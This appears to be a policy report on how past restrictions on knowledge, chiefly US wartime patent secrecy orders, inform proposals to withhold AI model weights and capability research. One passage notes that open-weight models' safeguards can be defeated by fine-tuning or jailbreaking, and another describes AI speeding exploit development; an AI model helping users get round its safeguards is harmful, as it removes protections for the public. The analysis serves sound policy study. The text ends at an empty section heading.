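# What Past Restrictions on Knowledge Suggest About Limiting Dangerous AI Knowledge

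## How access to knowledge is restricted and how the effects are measured

Governments, courts and research institutions have repeatedly changed who may obtain a body of knowledge. They have ordered inventors to keep silent, barred enemy scientists from conferences, lengthened copyrights and required licences for exports. A knowledge shock is an abrupt change in access that comes from outside the affected field. Economists have used such shocks to measure diffusion (the spread of knowledge to people who did not produce it) and follow-on innovation (later research, inventions and products that build on it).

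Governments and AI laboratories now face a similar choice about whether to withhold knowledge that could make AI dangerous, such as the files that make up a powerful model or a paper on how to build a better one. They need to know how much withholding it would slow misuse and how much it would slow everything else. The historical evidence bears mainly on the second effect, because researchers can trace delayed inventions in patents and journals, but attacks that nobody managed to carry out leave almost no record.

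### Four kinds of restriction

The most direct restriction is to forbid disclosure. Under compulsory secrecy, a government orders inventors not to reveal or patent an invention. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) counts more than 11,000 patent applications that the US patent office placed under such orders during the Second World War.

Ownership is a milder restriction, because anyone may read a patent or buy a copyrighted book, but the owner can charge for its use or refuse permission. Copyright on foreign science books kept many of them out of poorer American libraries until the United States relaxed it during the Second World War. In a VoxEU summary of their study, Biasi and Moser say the fall in book prices was a key reason for the research that followed.

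Restrictions can also cut contact between people. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies how the First World War and a later boycott separated scientists in Germany and its allied countries from colleagues in Britain, France and the United States.

Finally, a government can block the physical inputs people need to use the knowledge, instead of the knowledge itself, as the United States has done since 2022 by controlling sales of advanced AI chips to China. The usual tool is an export control, which requires a licence to transfer specified goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign persons or countries.

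Few real episodes involve only one kind of restriction. A wartime secrecy order silenced the inventor and also delayed the patent, so either could explain a drop in later invention. An export control can block a shipment of machines or stop an engineer from explaining them. Separating the kinds of restriction is still useful because each leaves a different route open. A company that cannot afford a licence can learn from the patent and invent around it. A laboratory without chips can still read published papers. A scientist cut off from colleagues abroad may still get their papers, but months late and with nobody to ask about them.

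### The AI knowledge at issue

Proposals to limit AI knowledge concern model weights, dual-use findings and publications relevant to AI capabilities. None of these is quite like a patent or a book. To get a patent, an inventor publishes a description of the invention and in return receives a temporary right, normally lasting twenty years, to stop others from using it. Readers can therefore learn how the invention works before they are free to sell it.

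Model weights are the numbers learned in training that, with the code to run them, make up a working AI model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first American state law on the safety of the most advanced models, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

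Someone who downloads a model's weights can use the model the same day but learns little about how its developer trained it, whereas a patent reveals how an invention works but restricts its use. The model also supplies much of the skill that a reader would need to apply knowledge from a book. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify). Users can also get past its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, or by jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that the safeguards fail. A developer who keeps the weights can still sell the model's answers over the internet, but a publisher can't sell the use of a book without letting people read it.

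Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For instance, a program that predicts which molecules are toxic can help a chemist avoid poisons or look for them. The dangerous part of a finding may be a few lines long. Patent law requires enough detail for a skilled reader to reproduce the invention, but a scientific paper can report a conclusion and leave out some of the steps, so partial withholding is at least possible. Inventors can safely publish patents because the threat of an infringement suit may deter rival companies, but that threat will not deter someone who wants to use a finding to poison people.

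Much also depends on what a determined reader could find anyway. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk accounts for this by excluding information from a model's output if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

A capability-relevant publication is a paper, code release or disclosure that would help others build more capable AI. It need not describe anything harmful. The worry is that it will bring stronger systems sooner and to more people, so any harm would be less direct than harm from a recipe for a pathogen. Rival laboratories that already have the chips and staff to act on what they read probably gain the most. Unless the authors hold a patent, they have no right to stop those laboratories from using the idea. Even a passing remark that a method works at large scale may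 save a competitor an expensive search.

### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Ideally, researchers would measure how a restriction affects later work by restricting randomly chosen fields and comparing them with fields left open. In practice, officials restrict the knowledge they think matters most, which makes simple comparisons unreliable. Gross found that patents under wartime secrecy orders went on to collect more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. This is more likely because reviewers had picked important inventions than because secrecy helped the inventions spread.

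Economists look for natural experiments, events that affect some people or fields but not similar ones, for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) illustrates the idea with a study of the minimum wage. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from $4.25 to $5.05, but neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border, where the labour markets were similar, and found that the increase had not reduced employment.

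Difference-in-differences turns such a comparison into a number, and Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design of its kind. The estimate is the change in an affected group minus the change over the same period in a comparison group. Take an invented case in which a restriction hits one field of chemistry and misses another:

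| Papers a year (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected field | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Comparison field | 10 | 11 | +1 |

The estimated effect is −2 − 1 = −3 papers a year. A simple before-and-after comparison would give −2, which understates the loss if the affected field would otherwise have grown to 11, as its neighbour did. The two fields don't have to start at the same level. If the affected field had gone from 20 papers to 18, the estimate would still be −3.

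The central assumption is that both fields would have moved in parallel without the restriction. In the notation of Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, slightly simplified:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | affected] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | comparison]

Here Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are a field's output before and after the event if no restriction reaches it, and E is the average over the fields in a group. Nobody can observe Y₂(0) for the affected field, because the restriction reached it. The assumption supplies an estimate, which is 10 + (11 − 10) = 11 in the invented example.

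Roth and colleagues also give two conditions for the method to work. First, the event must have no effect before it happens. If chemists hear that a restriction is coming and rush their papers into print, the "before" figure is too high. Second, the event must not affect the comparison group. Suppose that both invented fields would have stayed at 10 papers, but some of the affected chemists moved to the other field and wrote one paper there. The method still gives −3, although the affected field has lost only 2 papers and chemistry as a whole has lost only 1.

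Earlier years give a partial check on the parallel-trends assumption. If, in the invented example, the affected field published 14, 12 and 10 papers in the three years up to the event while the comparison field published 8, 9 and 10, the affected field was already losing 3 papers a year relative to the other, and the −3 afterwards continues that trend. If both fields had instead published 10 papers in each of those years, the −3 would be a sharp break from the earlier trend, and the restriction would be a much more likely cause.

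Iaria and colleagues applied this reasoning to real scientists. Before 1914, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research were to work from the opposing camp, mostly German, compared with 6% for American biologists. The war therefore cut biochemists off from more of the frontier research they relied on. Up to 1913, scientists who relied on frontier work from the opposing camp had been improving relative to those who relied on work from their own country, so any bias from those trends would make the estimated damage too small.

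Finding that two groups followed parallel trends before a restriction is weaker evidence than it seems. Roth and colleagues warn that tests for parallel earlier trends often have low power, meaning that they miss real differences, and that keeping only the studies that pass can itself distort results. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) goes further, stating that parallel earlier trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the parallel trends assumption to hold. One problem is that another change may coincide with the restriction. If a war delays foreign journals and also leads to graduate students being drafted, parallel trends over the ten years before the war cannot separate the two effects.

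Statisticians have responded with stricter tests. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) requires researchers to show that earlier differences were negligible, whereas the usual test checks only whether any can be detected. On data from a 2004 study of policing and car theft by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, this approach cast doubt on the published effect, which may reflect differences in trend that the usual test could not detect. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes ranking the change after the event among the changes of earlier years, so that a fall of 3 papers counts as evidence only if it is unusually large compared with those earlier changes.

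When an event reaches groups at different dates, as when a government adds firms to an export blacklist year by year, the older regression method partly compares newly affected groups with groups affected earlier. If the effects vary, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 estimates of this type from 116 economics papers. Newer methods gave the opposite sign in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the method, but much of that was noise. The sign changed and the two estimates differed by a statistically significant amount in only 2.8% to 3.9% of comparisons, so use of the older method is not enough reason to dismiss an older study of a knowledge shock.

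### What the studies count

The most common measure of follow-on work is the forward citation, a reference to a paper or patent in a later one. Its meaning depends on who added it. Examiners added most of the citations in older American patents while checking whether an invention was new, so Gross treats them as a sign that inventions are closely related, not as proof that the later inventor learned from the earlier patent. Scientists choose the references in their own papers, and in wartime they might deliberately avoid citing enemy research. Iaria and colleagues tested for this by looking at citations to prewar research. After 1914, citations to foreign prewar work held steady while citations to recent work from enemy countries fell, which suggests that scientists had not seen the newer papers.

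Reference lists don't capture all of a scientific paper's influence. For example, a 1972 American patent on monitoring brain waves mentions no scientific papers, not even those of Hans Berger, who laid the foundations of electroencephalography. To find such links, economists trace new technical words. Iaria and colleagues collected words that first appeared in a paper's title between 1905 and 1930 and searched for them in more than 2.5 million American patents, where "electroencephalogram" appeared 7 times and "magnetron" 9,638 times. Similarly, Gross took words that were new to patent titles during the Second World War and searched for them in later patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. In his study, the spread of a word can show either that others are building on an idea or that a secret has got out.

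The technique is crude in places. Scanning errors put the word "radar" into nineteenth-century patents for washing machines and cigar bundlers, so Gross took his new words only from titles. The technique also misses ideas that spread under a different name.

Patent counts are easy to collect, but they mislead when the event being studied is a change in patent law. Williams (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, explains that longer protection gives firms more reason to patent research they would have done anyway, so filings can rise without any increase in invention. She credits Josh Lerner with a solution. To judge a reform in Austria, he counted the patents that Austrians filed in Britain, where the law was fairly stable. Patent citations have a related limitation, because an invention without a patent cannot receive any. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman avoided this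 problem by studying patents that courts had invalidated, which later applicants must still cite where relevant.

Reported spending on research and development measures effort directly, so it helps distinguish a firm that has cut its research from one that has only stopped filing patents. It does not show whether the money produced anything, and a firm's total does not reveal the projects it dropped, which researchers studying restriction most need to find. Williams notes that drug companies keep no systematic records of promising compounds they abandoned because the patent system gave them too little reason to continue. Outsiders cannot distinguish these projects from ones that ended for lack of demand or a workable idea. In medicine, economists can partly make up for this by counting clinical trials, drug approvals and the diagnostic tests on sale, but few other fields have comparable records.

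## What theory predicts about withholding knowledge

Patent counts and citations can show that follow-on work declined after a restriction. Predicting whether another restriction would have the same effect requires an explanation of the decline. Two of the arguments below imply that withholding knowledge slows or wastes later research. A third implies that the people cut off will look for substitutes, and a fourth that withholding can prevent harm if publication would help attackers more than defenders. Each argument depends on a condition that only some restrictions meet.

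### Knowledge as an input to later knowledge

Most inventors build on someone else's work. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, pointed out that economists had mostly studied inventions in isolation and so had neglected what early inventors contribute to later ones. This becomes an argument against restricting knowledge if reusing an idea costs nothing extra and the people who would build on it can't get it, or something as good, elsewhere. On the first condition, Bryan and Williams (2021) write in *Innovation* that creating an idea costs the same whether one person or a thousand use it. If both conditions hold, a restriction takes an input away from later researchers and saves nothing. The loss can far exceed what the idea is worth by itself, since the whole value of a research tool may lie in the discoveries it makes possible.

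The main objection is that an owner who can charge for an idea has good reason to let others build on it. In *Intellectual Property*, Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) argue that if the owner and a follow-on inventor can agree on a licence before the inventor spends any money, they will make every product that adds to their joint profit. The breadth of the patent then affects only how they divide the profit.

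A lot depends on when the firms bargain. In a model that Jerry Green and Scotchmer published in 1995, a first idea costs c₁ and has no value as a product, but it allows a second firm to spend c₂ on a product worth v. Both steps are worth taking if v > c₁ + c₂. Suppose that c₁ is 20, c₂ is 60 and v is 100. If the firms negotiate before the second firm develops the product, it can agree to pay a fee of 30, which leaves each firm with a profit of 10. If they negotiate afterward, the second firm has already spent its 60, and they bargain over the full 100. An even split gives the second firm 50, a loss of 10, so it won't develop the product if it foresees this.

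Owners also sometimes refuse to license their inventions. James Watt would not license his steam engine patents to people who wanted to improve on them, and Gallini and Scotchmer cite the surge of delayed inventions that followed when the patents expired in 1800. Licensing is also likely to fail when a researcher needs permission from many owners at once. It also requires the later inventor to know that there is something to license, which is possible with a patent because its owner can be looked up, but not with an invention the inventor has never heard of. The argument from cumulative innovation is therefore stronger against secrecy orders than against patents or copyright.

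### Duplicated work and the reward for discovery

Secrecy can prevent research, but it can also lead to duplication. When several teams seek the same result and can't see each other's progress, some will repeat work that is already done. For example, Elisha Gray lost the race to patent the telephone to Alexander Graham Bell by two hours. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, compare such rivalry to a prisoner's dilemma. Both teams might gain if both disclosed their progress, but a team that discloses alone helps a competitor that has no reason to reciprocate.

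Lück and colleagues tested the argument on a change in American law. The US patent office used to publish applications only when it granted the patent, but for those filed from 29 November 2000, it began by default to publish after 18 months. If publication prevents repetition, examiners should less often have to reject later claims because an earlier patent already covers the same ground. Using three methods, one of which compared patents filed just before and just after the change, Lück and colleagues found that duplicated claims fell by between 2.9% and 14.3%. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied the same law by comparing American patents with European patents on the same inventions. They found that publishing about a year and a half earlier led to more follow-on citations, which also came sooner. Both results probably miss part of the effect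 on duplication, because patent records don't include teams that repeated someone's work and gave up before filing.

However, someone has to pay for the first discovery. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an inventor pays both to work out an idea and to make the product, while a copier pays only to make the product. An inventor who expects to be undercut may not bother. On this view, some exclusivity is needed to have a discovery to disclose at all, and patents are a compromise between exclusivity and disclosure.

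The objection is stronger in some industries than in others. Bryan and Williams report that several studies of stronger patent laws found no increase in research, although patents seem to matter in pharmaceuticals, chemicals and agriculture. Exclusivity can also cause duplication of its own, because firms racing for a patent ignore how their effort lowers everyone else's chance of winning. In a young industry, firms may even earn more by sharing. Bryan and Williams give the example of ironmakers in nineteenth-century England, for whom faster improvement of blast furnaces across the industry could be worth more than a patent on any one improvement.

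The objection defends patents and trade secrets more than government secrecy. An inventor under a secrecy order can't sell the invention freely, so rivals repeat the work, and the inventor still doesn't get the usual reward unless the government pays it.

### Substitutes for what is withheld

In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. H. J. Habakkuk later used this idea to explain why nineteenth-century America, where workers were scarce, mechanised rapidly. A restriction on knowledge or equipment works like a steep price rise for the people it targets. If they respond as Hicks expected, they will invest in replacing what they have lost. The restriction will then matter less each year, and it may create a new competitor.

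Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, shows that scarcity need not encourage innovation. Scarce labour makes labour-saving machines more attractive, but it also leaves fewer workers to use any new machine and lowers the profits of the firms that would buy one. Scarcity of an input encourages technology that lowers the input's marginal product (the extra output from one more unit of it) and discourages technology that raises it.

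The same reasoning applies to a company that can no longer buy advanced AI chips. The shortage gives the company more reason to look for ways to do the job on older chips, because these make each extra advanced chip less valuable. It gives the company less reason to develop training techniques that help only on huge clusters of advanced chips, because these make each extra chip more valuable. The incentive to develop more efficient software could go either way, since such software reduces the number of chips needed for a given model but gets more out of every chip.

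A burst of new invention also does not prove that a restriction has backfired. In Acemoglu's simplest case, firms choose their own technology in competitive markets without spillovers. A small shift in technology caused by scarcity then does not change net output, because the firms were already using the technology that suited them best. Scarcity can raise output through invention only if something, such as spillovers between firms or a monopoly supplier, had been holding technology back. Export controls provide the closest real test.

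Knowledge differs from labour or chips in that the substitute for a withheld idea may be the same idea, rediscovered by someone else.

### Information hazards and the balance between attackers and defenders

The case for withholding knowledge starts from the possibility that true information can do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines these hazards as risks from the spread, or potential spread, of such information. It distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, such as the thought that nuclear fission could power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many publicly known possibilities is the most dangerous.

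Secrecy works better against some of these hazards than others. An editor can cut a genetic sequence out of a paper, but once someone has demonstrated that a weapon works, everybody knows that it's possible to build one. Clumsy suppression can even create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

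To justify a restriction, one must also believe that it would keep the information from people who would misuse it, and that the harm prevented would exceed the benefits lost. Bostrom does not try to establish either in general. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may be much larger than the harms, and he warns that secrecy policies have often served special interests.

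Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, address what Bostrom leaves open, at least for security. Publishing a dangerous finding may help both attackers and the people trying to stop them. Attackers gain only if they are skilled enough to use the finding but not to have discovered it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if the finding tells them something new, if a defence exists, and if they can get it to everyone who needs it.

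Software flaws often meet the conditions under which disclosure helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and computers install it automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some knowledge doesn't help defenders at all. The design of a uranium centrifuge, for example, helps a country build a bomb but not protect people from one.

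Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research was often more like the locks. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. They counted only the security benefits of publishing, so a finding that fails their test might still be worth publishing for the research that would follow.

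Some researchers reply that withholding is pointless because somebody else will publish soon. Two master's students at Brown University made this point in 2019 by replicating GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI was releasing in stages. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise each can excuse publication by pointing to the others. That is a good answer if the others would follow the rule. It does not apply to a hostile government that can make the discovery itself, a possibility that Shevlane and Dafoe count separately.

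Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. Even in software, defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. To give defenders a head start, people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later, typically after 90 days. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, report that AI is eroding this head start by letting attackers turn a published patch into an exploit in hours instead of days or weeks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), defenders in critical sectors are also slow to adopt AI tools because they have no standard way to check the tools' reliability, a problem that doesn't hold attackers back.

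In Landolt and colleagues' game-theoretic model, defenders do best when they receive a new AI model before the public does. They gain no lead if it is released to everyone at once or withheld from everyone. Mozilla had such a head start with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it used to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. The game-theoretic result assumes that attackers stay a generation behind during the head start, and the estimates of what each side can do with AI came from a panel of language models used in place of human experts.

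### A simple model of delay

All four arguments depend on how long a restriction keeps knowledge from the people it targets. The model below illustrates why that matters. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

A restriction lasts T years. Leaks and independent rediscoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and the first of them puts the knowledge in the hands of misusers. Separate routes simply add up, so a leak rate of 0.2 and a rediscovery rate of 0.3 make λ = 0.5. The chance that misusers still lack the knowledge after t years is e^(−λt). Adding up that chance over the life of the restriction gives the expected delay:

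D = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

Let h be the harm averted by each year of delay and c the benefit lost in each year of restriction, in the same units. If a restriction lasts T years and causes D years of delay, it averts more harm than it loses in benefits when hD > cT.

With T = 3 and λ = 0.5, D is about 1.55 years, so h must exceed about 1.9c. Raising λ to 2 reduces D to about 0.5 years, so h must exceed about 6c. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

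| λ per year (average wait for a leak or rediscovery) | T = 1 year | T = 3 years | T = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (10 years) | 1.05c | 1.16c | 1.58c |
| 0.5 (2 years) | 1.27c | 1.93c | 5.03c |
| 2 (6 months) | 2.31c | 6.01c | 20.0c |

The threshold rises with T because a restriction stops delaying misusers once they have the knowledge, but still binds law-abiding people until it expires. When λ = 2, a ten-year restriction delays misusers by six months on average and law-abiding researchers by the full ten years.

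A restriction can therefore be worth having but last too long. An extra year at the end helps only if the knowledge is still secret by then, so extending the restriction is worthwhile only while he^(−λT) > c. When h > c, the best length is T = ln(h/c)/λ. If h is three times c, T is about 2.2 years when λ = 0.5 and less than seven months when λ = 2.

Early repeal would change the result considerably. If officials learned of every leak and lifted the restriction at once, its downsides would end when its benefits did. Restriction would then be worthwhile whenever h > c, however fast the knowledge escaped. In practice, officials may not learn of a leak, because thieves don't report their thefts and a foreign laboratory that rediscovers a secret may also keep it secret. The model also treats λ as constant. Bostrom suggests that leakage may speed up as a country pulls further ahead of its rivals,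 in which case the most advanced knowledge would be the hardest to keep secret.

λ can differ between groups of people. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) gives sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders separate rates for finding a substitute for a withheld AI model, and shows that restriction gives the adversaries an advantage exactly when their rate is higher. He assumes baseline rates of 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, immediate release would raise the adversaries' chance of having the capability two years later by about 15 percentage points and the defenders' by about 25. For opportunistic attackers with no other way to get it, the increase would be close to 100 points, so Commey does not conclude that release is always better.

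Partial access could lower c, because approved researchers could carry on working, but each additional person with access could leak the knowledge. It could also give defenders time to prepare, which the simple model leaves out. Commey's condition for a useful head start is that defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need a year on average, with the same kind of randomness, and the head start lasts three years, they succeed about 66% of the time when λ = 0.5 and 33% when λ = 2. A success could be worth far more than the delay, since the protection remains after the secret is out.

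The model's most serious omission is catastrophic harm. It treats harm as a steady yearly flow, but people may fear a single irreversible event from a pathogen or a very capable AI system. One could set h equal to the yearly chance of the event multiplied by the loss, but a 1% chance makes h ten times as large as a 0.1% chance, and history offers little basis for choosing between them. If the danger after a delay of 1.55 years is as great as it would have been at the start, the delay only postpones such an event.

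## Inventions ordered secret in the Second World War and since

The model of delay assumes a value for the benefit lost to secrecy. Economists can estimate part of that benefit from inventions that the US government ordered inventors to keep secret. Most of the evidence comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued about one secrecy order for every 25 patent filings and then lifted most of the orders on a single day.

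### The wartime programme

The patent office first issued secrecy orders towards the end of the First World War. Congress revived the power on 1 July 1940, soon after the fall of France. Public Law 700 let the Commissioner of Patents withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret for as long as disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". At first, an inventor who disobeyed could lose only the patent. In August 1941 Congress added penalties of up to two years in prison and a fine of $10,000, and it barred Americans from applying for foreign patents on their inventions without permission. The 1940 law was due to expire after two years, but in 1942 Congress extended it for the rest of the war.

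Gross reconstructed the review process from government archives. Each patent application went to one of 65 examining divisions, whose chief examiner forwarded anything related to national defence to a special office. Staff from four agencies read it there: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid companies and universities to do military research. One reviewer wrote that he asked whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information.

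Secrecy orders were much easier to impose than to lift. A recommendation from any one agency was enough to impose an order, and the inventor could not appeal. Lifting an order early required all four agencies to agree, which took two to six months, and one official noted a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

Army records list 11,182 secrecy orders by mid-June 1945, and Gross puts the final total at about 11,200. The orders were concentrated in a few fields, many of which also had civilian uses. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, 45% of those in cryptography had received a secrecy order, as had 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber.

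On 30 August 1945 a new commissioner, Casper Ooms, met the agencies and issued a general order that would end all outstanding secrecy orders on 30 November. The agencies could ask for exceptions before then. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear inventions. Officials at the August meeting also discussed keeping the system in peacetime, and some feared that this would slow technical progress and lead inventors to hide their work.

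### Effects on the firms

A company that receives a secrecy order may conclude that the whole field is a bad investment. The order can also endanger the company's patent rights abroad. National Cash Register, for example, risked losing its rights in Britain because the American order stopped it from pursuing an application there.

Gross examined whether companies left the fields affected by secrecy orders. He studied companies and other patent owners that had patented in a field before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order in it. For each owner, he calculated the share of its wartime applications in the field that were ordered secret. He then tested whether owners with a high share became less likely to file any patent in that field after the war than they had been in the early 1930s.

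Gross estimates that an owner whose patent applications in a field had all been ordered secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with almost none ordered secret. The gap was 30 points in 1951–55 and still 25 points in 1956–60, long after the wartime orders had ended. Gross suggests that companies found it expensive to rebuild teams and expertise they had given up, or feared new orders under the peacetime law that followed.

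The exit came mainly from owners without OSRD contracts. Their gap was about 40 points in the first decade after the war, while contractors showed no detectable change. Among small owners, with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the gap reached 67 points in 1946–50. A small company with no government customer had fewer other projects to turn to and no buyer for what it couldn't sell publicly.

The result for small owners is less certain than its size suggests. Owners that would later have a high share of their applications ordered secret had already fallen 27 points behind in 1935–39, before the programme began, although that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An owner also has a share of 100% if its only wartime application received an order, and such occasional inventors might well have stopped anyway.

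Some companies may also have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross doubts that this explains much, because large companies are better placed to rely on trade secrets and so should have reacted more than small ones. As a whole, the patent classes with the highest rates of secrecy still grew quickly before, during and after the war, apart from a drop in 1946–48 that may simply reflect the end of military research. Gross could not find a clean comparison group for whole fields, so the effect on total invention remains unknown.

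Product catalogues from Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, offer limited evidence of how secrecy affected sales. Gross searched five editions for chemical terms that were new to patent titles during the war, 45 of them from secret patents and 527 from others. The 1944 catalogue included none of the secret patents' terms and 50 of the others, and the 1946 edition included one and 59. By 1955 the rates were similar, at 13% for the secret patents' terms and 15% for the others. This pattern is consistent with a temporary block on sales, but the numbers are small, since only about four of the 45 terms would have appeared in 1944 at the ordinary rate. Customers may also have bought substitutes sold under other names.

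### Effects on later inventions

Because reviewers had picked important inventions for secrecy, Gross compared inventions that stayed secret for a long time with those that stayed secret only briefly, rather than simply comparing secret patents with open ones.

The mass rescission makes this possible. An inventor who applied in July 1940 and received an order could remain under it for more than five years, while one who applied in June 1945 would be free of it within about five months. Nobody applying in 1940 knew when the war would end, so inventors could not have chosen their filing dates to shorten the secrecy.

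Gross measured whether each patent had been cited at least once by 1979. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with other patents of the same year and technical class, then measured how the gap between them changed from 1940 filings to 1945 filings (a difference-in-differences estimate). He also used 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open. These patents would probably show a similar pattern if something other than secrecy had made military inventions of 1945 more useful to later inventors than those of 1940.

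The table shows how much longer secret patents took to issue and how much their chance of receiving any citation changed. The citation figures are in percentage points, relative to 1940 filings.

| Year of filing | Extra wait for the patent (years) | Chance of a citation, non-contractors | Chance of a citation, OSRD contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | baseline | baseline |
| 1941 | 2.3 | +2.6 | −5.0 |
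| 1942 | 1.3 | +4.8 | −1.6 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +8.6 | −4.0 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +12.9 | −1.6 |

Among non-contractors, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than comparable patents that reviewers had left open. Those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited, as expected for important inventions that had been secret for only a few months. Since 86% of all non-contractors' patents received at least one citation, this 12.9-point difference makes the 1945 patents nearly 15% more likely to be cited. The patents that reviewers considered but left open showed no such trend.

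Of the citation figures in the table, only those for non-contractors in 1943 and 1945 are significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Gross found no detectable effect for contractors or for the full sample. Because contractors held between 60% and 80% of the secret patents, he found measurable harm to follow-on innovation for only a minority of the inventions the government suppressed.

Reviewers do not seem to have distorted the comparison by becoming more selective during the war, which would have made the later secret patents better inventions. They ordered secrecy for about 25% of the applications they considered in 1941 and about 40% in 1945, which suggests they became less selective, if anything. The length of secret patents, which helps predict citations, also stayed stable. The result does not seem to come from weapons designs from 1940 being obsolete by the end of the war,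 because removing firearms, ammunition and explosives barely changed it.

Gross also separated citations by other patent owners from citations by the same owner. A company already knows about its own inventions, so a secrecy order should affect only other people's follow-on work. He found a clear effect on citations by others and no significant effect on owners' citations of their own patents, although the latter estimate was imprecise.

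Most of the missing citations fell within a short period. Compared with secret patents from 1940, those from 1945 were 23 percentage points more likely to be cited by a patent filed three years later, and 19 points more likely to be cited by one filed four years later. Gross found no significant difference at longer intervals. He concludes that secrecy caused a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions, but that inventors later took up the hidden ideas.

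American patents did not list citations until February 1947, so many early citations of the 1940 inventions are missing. Reviewers had picked important inventions, which would have been cited more than ordinary patents even without secrecy. The missing records could hide more of that lead in 1940 than in 1945, which would look like an effect of secrecy. However, the patents that reviewers considered but left open were also more important than average, and their lead over ordinary patents did not grow between 1940 and 1945. Missing records are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

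New technical words provide a second check that doesn't depend on printed citations. Words from non-contractors' secret patents of 1940 appeared in relatively few later patent titles. For words from 1943 and 1944, the pattern more than reversed. The sample is small and contains no new words from secret patents filed in 1945.

### Why contractors escaped the effect

Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. A 1942 memorandum describes how an applicant could petition to disclose an invention to "reliable and responsible persons" whose help was needed to develop or manufacture it. If such sharing kept secrecy from hindering follow-on work, that would be encouraging for vetted access to AI models.

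However, any company that received a secrecy order could apply for permission to disclose its invention, whether or not it was a contractor. The order that the patent office sent to the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company, one of several that Gross reproduces, forbade disclosure without the commissioner's written permission, but let the company discuss the invention with government officials whose work concerned it. Contractors probably found it easier to name an approved military supplier and get a quick answer, but Gross did not compare contractors who obtained permission with those who did not.

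Contractors also differed greatly from other firms. They included Bell Labs, General Electric, Westinghouse and Du Pont, and by Gross's counts 27% of them had filed more than 100 patents in the 1930s, compared with less than 1% of other firms. Later inventors may have watched these companies' work closely and caught up quickly once the orders ended. The contractors also had government money to continue the research themselves, and their staff may have exchanged ideas through military projects without formal permission.

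The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, because a direct comparison of their trends was also statistically significant. But that comparison doesn't identify the cause. The best evidence that permission to share made the difference would come from two similar companies with similar secret inventions, where only one company was allowed to share. Without that evidence, the contractor result shows that secrecy doesn't always reduce later citations, but it doesn't show that a permit system would prevent the reduction.

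### Whether the orders kept the secrets

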